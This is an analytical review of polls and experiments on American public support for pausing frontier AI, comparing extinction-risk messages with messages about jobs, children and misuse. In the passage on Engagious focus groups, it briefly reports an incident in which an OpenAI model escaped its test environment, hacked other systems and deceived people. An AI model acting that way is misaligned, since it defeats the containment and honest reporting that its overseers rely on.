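Privacy is another possible motive. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that majorities think AI will put their personal information at risk. Messages may appeal to some of these motives more effectively than others. In a test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk the least.

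Some supporters of a pause know little about AI and want it halted until someone can reassure them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the people who knew least about current AI were the least swayed by the risk of extinction. Yet Bryson Gillette found that an immediate pause until AI is proven safe was their second most popular approach, after slow and heavily regulated development. It was not in the top three among the most knowledgeable. These are only rankings, so the most knowledgeable may have backed a pause just as often but liked other kinds of regulation more. And 39 per cent of the least knowledgeable also supported unrestricted development, which suggests that some of them agreed with almost any approach on offer.

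Politicians who call for a pause give reasons besides extinction. William Lawrence, who became the Democratic nominee for a US House seat in Michigan in August 2026, wanted a pause on both AI models and data centre construction. The dangers he listed were a bioweapon, authoritarians using AI to entrench their power, and a rogue AI hacker "taking down the economy". According to Common Dreams, he won the nomination partly by appealing to voters' fears about data centres. Voters who shared all these concerns could support a mandated pause and still not name AI when the Observatory asked them what might cause human extinction.

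## Whether telling people about extinction risk raises support for a pause

A correlation between fear of AI and support for a pause cannot show that a campaign about extinction would win new supporters. The campaign's message would have to change what people believe about AI, and the new belief would have to change what they want the government to do. If a film convinces 30 of every 100 viewers that AI could cause human extinction, and 10 of those 30 then come to favour a pause, support among viewers rises by 10 points. If the film convinces 60 viewers but only 2 of them come to favour a pause, support rises by 2 points.

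Most researchers have tested only whether a message about AI risk changes people's beliefs. Some have also asked about policy, but usually about regulation in general. Very few have shown people a message about extinction and then asked whether they support a pause.

### From message to belief

Alexia Georgiadis ran the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, which covered 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Everyone answered the same questions before and after seeing a news article or video about extinction risk from AI. On average, 40 per cent of participants named AI for the first time as a possible cause of extinction or ranked it higher than before. The share ranged from 26 to 64 per cent, depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

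The 40 per cent figure is easy to overrate, because people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction are very likely to name AI when asked to list three possible causes of extinction. The figure also includes only people who moved up, without subtracting any who moved down.

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace reports an experiment she ran with Nathan Young. They gave each of about 500 Americans one of eleven short arguments about AI risk, and asked before and after how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Afterwards, 20 per cent gave a higher probability, 15 per cent a lower one and 65 per cent the same one. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. Counting only the people whose estimates rose would therefore overstate how persuasive the arguments were.

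Grace and Young included a dummy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven, and two of the real arguments were less effective than the dummy at raising estimates of the risk. Some people evidently respond to being told there is a danger, or just give a slightly different number the second time. In an earlier and much smaller round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. Grace calls the exercise "small and scrappy", so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But a real campaign would also meet counterarguments, which most studies of such messages leave out.

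*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total and published their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned people to read no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. On a 1 to 5 scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a 1 to 10 scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be chance after adjusting for the number of tests.

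Messages about extinction change beliefs, but the measured change is small when there is a control group. The rises that Hoes and Gilardi found were 3 to 7 per cent of the length of the scale. The Observatory measured concern before and after news items in April 2023 and found rises of 7 to 15 per cent. Its lack of a control group probably explains part of the gap, though headlines are also weaker than a whole article or video, and the questions differed.

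Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development. In their article they analyse only beliefs, but the data are public, so other researchers could check whether the headlines also changed policy views.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after they could match, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

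People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, raising them by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points. The average among the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two of them changed their answer. A campaign may therefore have the most to gain among people who have never heard the argument, or people new to the subject may just be less sure of their first estimates.

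People who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical of the public, and 93 per cent of this audience agreed before the talk that extinction risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that some people may have felt social pressure to give a higher risk estimate afterwards. Kestin and Soares did not ask about a pause, and they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone could put the risk at 70 per cent and still think that ordinary safety rules would reduce it.

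The way a writer presents a risk also affects how much it concerns readers. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. All the stories raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did. Extinction is hard to present this way because it would have eight billion victims and there is no past case to describe.

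### The Observatory's pause questions

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory asked between 300 and 350 Americans about a pause before and after they saw a news item. Fifty people saw each item.

After the items, the share who said yes to a pause by the laboratories rose from 24 to 39 per cent, and the share who said yes to a pause imposed by the government rose from 22 to 35 per cent. "Maybe" hardly changed, so "no" fell by nearly as much as "yes" rose. Opponents of a government pause had outnumbered supporters by two to one, but afterwards supporters were slightly ahead, by 35 per cent to 31.

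Among participants who wanted the laboratories to pause, the share who also wanted the government to enforce it rose from 70 to 80 per cent. This group also grew, so the results imply that the share of all participants who wanted both kinds of pause rose from about 17 to 31 per cent. Among those who rejected a pause by the laboratories, opposition to a government one stayed at about 85 per cent.

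The table gives the results by news item. "Higher awareness" is the share of participants who newly named AI as a cause of extinction or ranked it higher. The ranges follow from the Observatory's ordering of the items.

| News item | Higher awareness (per cent) | Rise in average extinction estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) | Rise in likelihood of voting (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
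| CNN: Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause | 48 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CNBC: Gary Marcus on why AI needs a six-month pause | 48 | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Time: Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48 | 11 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| The Economist: how to stop AI going rogue | 52 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Time: Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | 30 to 48 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Fox News article: an AI pioneer on AI wiping out humanity | 30 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
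| Fox News video: the White House responds to concerns | 30 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Support for a pause ended up highest in the CNBC and CNN groups. In both, 54 per cent supported a pause by the laboratories, while 52 per cent (CNBC) and 44 per cent (CNN) supported a government-imposed pause. Support generally rose, but the share supporting a pause by the laboratories fell after a Fox News item.

The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trust explains much of this. More than 80 per cent of participants expressed some trust in each of the other outlets it compared, but only 55 to 62 per cent did so for Fox News. Lower trust in Fox News is to be expected on a panel that leans liberal, and conservatives might have responded differently. The Fox News decline may also be due to chance, since in a group of 50, three people changing their minds would produce a 6-point fall. Even the 54 per cent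 in the CNN group has a margin of error of about 14 points.

The Observatory asked how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause, but not which way they would vote. The scores therefore don't measure support for a pause, since a person certain to vote against it would also score 10.

### Awareness or advocacy?

With at least 300 participants, a 13-point rise in support for a government pause is too large to be chance. News events cannot explain it either, because people answered both sets of questions in the same survey. But the survey had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from the information about extinction.

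Demand effects probably account for some of the measured effect, since participants answered the same question about a pause just before and just after an item on the dangers of AI. A wish to seem consistent would instead make people stick to their first answer, so the true effect could in principle be larger than the Observatory measured. That seems less likely, because the cue was so obvious.

A more serious problem is that several of the items themselves argued for a pause. CNN showed a leading AI researcher explaining why AI experiments must be paused, and CNBC's headline said AI needs a six-month pause, almost exactly what the Observatory then asked about. Viewers may have agreed with Marcus or Russell without thinking much about extinction.

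The title of The Economist's item was about how to stop AI going rogue and did not call for a halt. The item raised awareness and concern as much as CNN's and CNBC's did, or slightly more. Yet it did not produce the highest support for a pause, and it raised the likelihood of voting by less than CNN's item did. The three largest rises in that likelihood all followed items whose titles called for a pause or a shutdown. The groups were small, so this is only a hint that advocacy had an effect beyond that of awareness alone.

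### From belief to policy

Johanna Roniger came closer to a proper test in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. Roniger then asked about a six-month pause and about regulation by a federal agency, using wording modelled on the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll.

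The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9 per cent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article also had the strongest effect on support for a pause. Support was higher among people who felt more fear while reading and lower among those who felt more hope.

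Support for regulation followed a different pattern, rising above the control group's level with all three articles. It was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. People who were more afraid still tended to support regulation more, but so did people who believed it would work, and that belief seems to have mattered more than fear. Campaigners who say the danger is real but manageable may therefore win support for safety rules while giving people less reason to want a pause.

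Roniger's experiment is the best support for the argument from awareness, because participants were randomly assigned to articles, so prior dislike of AI can't explain the articles' effect. But Roniger did not randomly assign fear itself, and those who felt most afraid while reading may have been the most hostile to AI beforehand. She also wrote the articles and accepts that they differed in more than emotion. She says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and about one test in twenty will look significant by chance when there is no real effect. The articles covered misuse as well as loss of control, so their effects can't be attributed solely to the risk of extinction by AI.

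Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, for about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and about 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. He did not ask about a pause. The study cannot establish Wilson's conclusion that public views are very easy to change, because nobody read an unrelated text for comparison and participants judged for themselves how much they had changed. Some may also have said they were more concerned out of politeness to the researcher who gave them the text.

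Focus groups suggest that people can support restrictions on AI without believing that it poses an extinction risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 at which liberals and conservatives used dials to rate messages about AI. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing, a "kill switch" and reports on dangerous incidents, but not a pause. If people already want such measures for other reasons, a message about extinction can add little support. A pause is a stronger restriction, so belief in the risk could still affect support for it.

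Engagious also had trouble convincing people of the danger. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants then found the future dangers much more plausible, according to Engagious. It made other changes in the second round too, and focus groups cannot measure the size of an effect. Still, Grace and Young similarly found that, of all their arguments, the appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk.

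Larger experiments on AI and policy have mostly covered other topics. For example, Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial with 3,500 to 4,000 participants, mainly from low- and middle-income countries. They planned to give people information on AI skills, job losses, job opportunities, bias, privacy or geopolitics, and then measure their support for regulation. Their plan has no message about extinction or question about a pause.

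### How long the effect lasts

A campaign needs people to keep supporting a pause until a legislature votes on it. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects in April 2023. Georgiadis did not follow up with participants either, but cites earlier research in which about half of the effect of such messages tended to persist.

Studies of other political subjects suggest that less than half of the effect lasts beyond the first few weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the conversation. By then the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and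 that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

If the Observatory's 13-point rise in support for a government pause were entirely genuine and faded at the same rates, about 5 points would remain after a month and 2 points after ten months. These figures are rough because the effects of a chatbot's arguments about taxes or welfare may fade faster or slower than the effect of a warning about extinction. A campaign can also repeat its message, and new incidents can reinforce it.

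Effects may also shrink outside surveys, where people aren't paid to concentrate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares two attempts to change opinions about a universal basic income. A single open conversation within a survey shifted opinion by roughly 17 to 25 points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion in a field experiment would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 point, and the effect could have been zero. The two treatments differed in more than their setting, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a message that raises support by 13 points in a survey would probably raise it by much less in the country as a whole.

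### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better experiment would separate awareness from advocacy by randomly assigning people to four groups.

| | No case for a pause | A case for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of extinction | A text on an unrelated subject | Arguments for a pause based on jobs and corporate power |
| Extinction explained | An account of how AI could cause extinction, with no policy | The same account, followed by arguments for a pause |

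Comparing the two groups in the left-hand column would show the effect of awareness without advocacy. If the account of extinction raised people's estimates of the risk but not their support for a pause, the change in belief would not have translated into support for the policy. If it raised both, the researchers could estimate how much the change in belief increased support. For example, if the share of people who saw extinction as a real possibility rose by 40 percentage points and support for a pause rose by 8, one in five of the newly convinced would have become a supporter, provided the text worked only by changing that belief. The text might also have made people distrust AI companies, so the researchers should measure distrust too. Some participants should also read a rebuttal, since the public will hear one.

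The pause question should say that the government would impose the pause, what would stop and when the pause would end. People should also choose between a pause, mandatory safety standards and no new rules, because many supporters of a pause prefer standards when a pollster offers them. To limit demand effects, the researchers could ask about policy weeks later, in a survey on several subjects that appears to come from someone else.

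All this takes a lot of people. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public about evenly, the number needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d is roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share in favour. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all. A 2-point difference takes 10,000 in each. Groups of 300, about the size of Roniger's, can reliably detect only differences of 12 points or so on such a question. A follow-up after one month is therefore realistic, but one after ten months might miss whatever effect was left.

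The researchers should also ask people to take an action, such as writing to Congress. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in another, but the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of AI, telling people about extinction risk might raise stated support for a pause without producing many more letters to Congress, and a campaign that wants letters might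 do better to approach people who already support a pause.

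## Which risks move people: extinction, jobs, children or misuse

Voters might support a law halting frontier AI because they want to prevent human extinction, save jobs or protect children from chatbots, and the law would be the same in each case. Campaigners could therefore argue for a pause without mentioning extinction, and some people who take that danger seriously advise them to talk about something else.

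Most of the evidence for this advice is about which messages people find compelling or which risks worry them, not whether they support a pause. A parent might find a story about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager far more compelling than a warning about superintelligence, and worry about it for weeks, but want age limits on chatbots rather than a pause on frontier AI.

### A contest between messages

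In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors argue that campaigners should start with jobs and children, not extinction. Trippenbach and one co-author work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risks. The other two work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four accept that AI could cause extinction and want policies to reduce that risk, so they have no obvious motive to make extinction messages look weak. But Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in earlier research, and the four present their message test as confirming that finding.

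A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents came from online panels with demographic quotas, and their answers were weighted by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

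This method, maximum difference scaling, stops people from calling everything important. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

(B − W) / N,

where N is the number of times the message appeared, B the number of times people picked it as most compelling and W the number of times they picked it as least compelling. Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times. If people had picked one as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, it would have scored 0.2.

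Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to misuse, did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all. The paper's summary ranks existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

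The scores are relative. Each question produces one favourite and one reject, so some theme has to come last even if every message is powerful. Jobs would rank above extinction if messages about jobs raised support for a pause by 12 points and messages about extinction raised it by 10, but also if the effects were 2 points and zero. The test can't distinguish between these cases because Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask about a pause or any other policy. Their stated aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. That measure still relies on people's guesses about their own behaviour, and it doesn't specify what the petition would demand.

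Their focus groups also cast doubt on whether concern about jobs would mobilise people. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down the average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme averaged zero. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the style, since jobs and children did better than the other themes whatever the style. That is some evidence that the results don't just reflect the particular messages tested, but a better message about extinction might still have done well. In Engagious' focus groups, for example, the account of a real incident worked better than executives'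 warnings.

### Why might extinction messages do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, one of which is that people avoid thinking about death. Experiments on "terror management theory" suggest that people reminded that they will die become defensive and cling to what they already believe. A warning that AI will kill everyone may therefore catch people's attention but make them dismiss it.

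Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, while something that adds its original size each month is only 13 times as large. Someone who expects the slower kind of growth will find it far-fetched that AI could improve itself beyond human control within a few years.

The last is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. Many people have lost a job or know someone who has, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

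The message test doesn't show why existential risk ranked where it did. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that the explanations apply to AI. Some of their results count against the first explanation. Weapons of mass destruction should also remind people of death, yet that theme scored higher than inequality and mental health. In the focus groups, participants responded to the theme of children by bringing up two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Apparently people will engage with a message about death if they can picture how it would happen. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the score for weapons, and they may be right.

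The test provides no evidence on exponential growth because it did not measure how well people understood the concept. Personal relevance fits the results best, but imperfectly. People aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many of them must have retired. Messages about children also ranked second among people without children. Both groups may have been thinking of relatives, or people may respond to any danger that is easy to imagine.

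Many people may also have ordinary reasons for setting extinction aside. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that, among people who gave reasons for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, the most common reason was that other priorities mattered more, particularly climate change. It was mentioned by 36 per cent of them. People can't always identify their own motives, so this does not rule out an unconscious fear of death. But climate change is also deadly and hard to relate to one's own life, so neither avoiding thoughts of death nor a lack of personal relevance easily explains why these people put it ahead of AI.

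### How likely and how severe people think each risk is

Extinction messages may also seem less compelling because people think extinction is unlikely, however terrible it would be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, reports a survey from October 2023, now rather old, that asked about likelihood and impact separately. It covered 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts, and 18 scenarios ranging from monopolies, lost privacy and job losses to cyberattacks, terrorist attacks, war with China and human extinction. People rated the chance of each within "a decade or two" from 0 to 100 per cent, and its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

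Voters and experts both thought the existential scenarios (extinction, the collapse of civilisation and an AI dictatorship) were much less likely than the other risks but more severe. Voters generally rated the risks as more likely than experts did, including the existential scenarios, and as more severe. The difference in severity was especially large for misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

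A voter who thinks extinction would be the worst outcome but is unlikely could reasonably find a warning about jobs more compelling. This explanation doesn't depend on a special theory about fear of death. It also suggests that a campaign should give people evidence that the danger is real, since they already accept that extinction would be terrible.

After rating all 18 scenarios, voters and experts chose a pace for AI progress. Voters were more likely than experts to choose slowing or pausing, and less likely to choose the current rate or a faster one. But everyone had just read about every kind of danger, so these answers cannot show which danger made voters cautious. The samples were also weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers to get their 120 experts. They had to weight the voters so heavily that, by their own correction, the 396 who passed the attention checks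 were equivalent to a random sample of about 140, which implies a margin of error of about 8 points.

When asked who should manage most of the risk, over half of voters chose international treaties and organisations and about 26 per cent chose the companies, which leaves less than a quarter for national governments. This result is awkward for supporters of a pause imposed by the US government, but national governments would have to enforce an international pause, so some voters who chose treaties might also support a national law.

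### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Other critics worry that extinction messages are effective enough to distract the public from AI's present risks. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses extreme risks, the editors of *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. If they are right, a campaign about extinction would weaken public concern about bias, misinformation and job losses, and might alienate people who would otherwise support a pause because of those problems.

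Hoes and Gilardi tested this in the same three experiments in which they found a small rise in belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and introductions to read like the *New York Times*.

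The table shows how the headlines about existential risks changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with seeing no headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change (points) | Adjusted p-value |
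|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
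| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are upward. The exception, from May, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the larger June study did not reproduce it. In June, people in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

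This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about other harms from AI, but it does not settle what happens in politics. People can rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them, while a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts that the experiments weigh against the idea that extinction narratives simply distract individuals, but leaves open how those narratives affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

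*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers that political version of the objection, including the claim that talk of extinction leads politicians to legislate for the future. It concludes that the distraction claims are largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because attention to immediate harms might have grown even faster without that discussion.

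### Does a different danger change support for the same restriction?

A direct test would give people texts that differed only in the danger described, then ask everyone the same question about a pause. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, comes fairly close. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks before each set of proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

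People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, and this preference was about equally strong for all three uses of AI. People considering lost jobs therefore seem to want caution about as much as people considering autonomous weapons.

Who people wanted in charge of AI depended on what it was used for. They preferred government to companies for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between the two for workplace uses. If the same is true of a pause, arguments about jobs might make people want more caution in general without adding much support for a government mandate. This is speculative because Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about a pause or extinction, their results combine seven countries, and the three uses of AI differ in more than their risks.

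Warnings about jobs do not always change policy views either, even when they make people more worried. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned Americans to read either no forecast or one saying that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for responses such as retraining. The experiment did not compare job loss with other risks, and retraining helps workers adapt to AI rather than restricting it.

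Messages on other subjects have changed views on regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which a positive account of AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidies. Opponents of a pause would use messages like this whichever danger its campaigners emphasised.

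The danger people have in mind may also affect which remedy they want. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on tests of more than 1,000 political videos and finds that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example message warns that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years and promises a new job, health care and secure housing to anyone who loses work to AI, but it doesn't propose slowing AI down. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the 75 per cent figure has no credible basis, so a more accurate warning might be less persuasive.

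Trippenbach and colleagues hope concern about everyday harms will lead to broader rules. They suggest anger about suicides linked to chatbots could produce mandatory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that the process could stall at age restrictions or parental controls. None of the measures they list is a pause, and halting the training of new models would leave today's chatbots in use. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build support for a pause by talking about children.

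The risk of extinction is a more direct reason to stop building stronger systems, since the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet. Extinction messages might therefore be less compelling on average but win more support for a pause among the people they convince. There is little evidence for this. In Roniger's experiment, a frightening article about catastrophic risk raised support for a six-month pause, but the experiment included no article about jobs or children for comparison.

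### Is there a majority for rules aimed at extinction?

Two polls from 2026 seem to contradict the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 claim that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk, "as opposed to, for example, job loss", was still unlikely. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC in September 2026 that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84 per cent of likely voters, including 87 per cent of Democrats and 82 per cent of Republicans, agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should ensure it was addressed.

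Neither question mentions extinction. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his own. To someone like him, "human control" could mean a person at the wheel. The AP-NORC respondents were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as to want it to prioritise human control. Only about half wanted it to prioritise promoting innovation, and slightly fewer wanted it to prioritise competing with China.

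The AI Policy Institute's statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no specific law or drawback. Another question in its survey is a better test of the Observatory's view. Voters chose between no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity, and the mandatory standards with guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control. They preferred the standards by 78 per cent to 8. Some probably would have chosen any regulation over none, but these rules were about catastrophe and did not mention jobs.

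The Existential Risk Observatory therefore looks too pessimistic if "regulation" includes safety standards. Its doubts are more convincing when applied to a mandated pause, because most voters in the same survey preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems.

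## How firm the support is when a pause has costs

A poll that asks only whether people support a pause on frontier AI measures the direction of their opinion, but not its strength (how intensely they hold it), its salience (how important the issue is to them compared with others), or whether they would still support a pause after hearing its drawbacks. A voter counted as a supporter can hold that opinion weakly, care far more about rent, and change her mind on learning that a pause might delay a cancer drug.

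### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent of people said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Two of the pollsters let people choose between slowing and stopping. In CBS News' poll of 16 to 18 September, 43 per cent wanted companies to slow their AI research and development and 12 per cent wanted them to stop. A week later, Quinnipiac found 47 per cent for slowing and 30 per cent for stopping.

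Stopping development of powerful AI systems was more popular in Quinnipiac's poll than in CBS's, probably because Quinnipiac's option lasted only "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS set no end point. Both pollsters asked what companies should do, so neither result shows support for a law.

Public First's poll for Politico, from the same month, seems to show much more support for a halt. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. The other answer Landymore mentions was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. If Public First offered no option to slow down, people who wanted slower progress had to choose between a pause and continuing as before. At least three-quarters of that 48 per cent would have preferred something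 milder than stopping, judging by CBS's figures, or at least a third, judging by Quinnipiac's.

### How strongly people feel

In Verasight's 2025 poll on a temporary pause, 36 per cent strongly supported the pause and 5 per cent strongly opposed it. Strong feeling was less common in Verasight's January 2024 poll of 1,000 adults, *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*. In that poll, 47 per cent leaned towards slowing AI down, including 24 per cent who were fully in favour, while 24 per cent leaned towards speeding it up, including 10 per cent who were fully in favour. The two questions are too different to conclude that feelings hardened between the polls.

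People feel strongly about regulation too. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40 per cent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). These voters may still prefer regulation to a pause, as most respondents did when the AI Policy Institute offered both.

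In Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 survey, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it (50 per cent) than those who said they knew hardly anything (31 per cent). Among all adults, the share was 38 per cent. Respondents rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it.

### What happens when pollsters name a cost

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. Another 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News offered a similar choice to 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. About eight in ten favoured careful development to manage risks, and about two in ten favoured rapid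 development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

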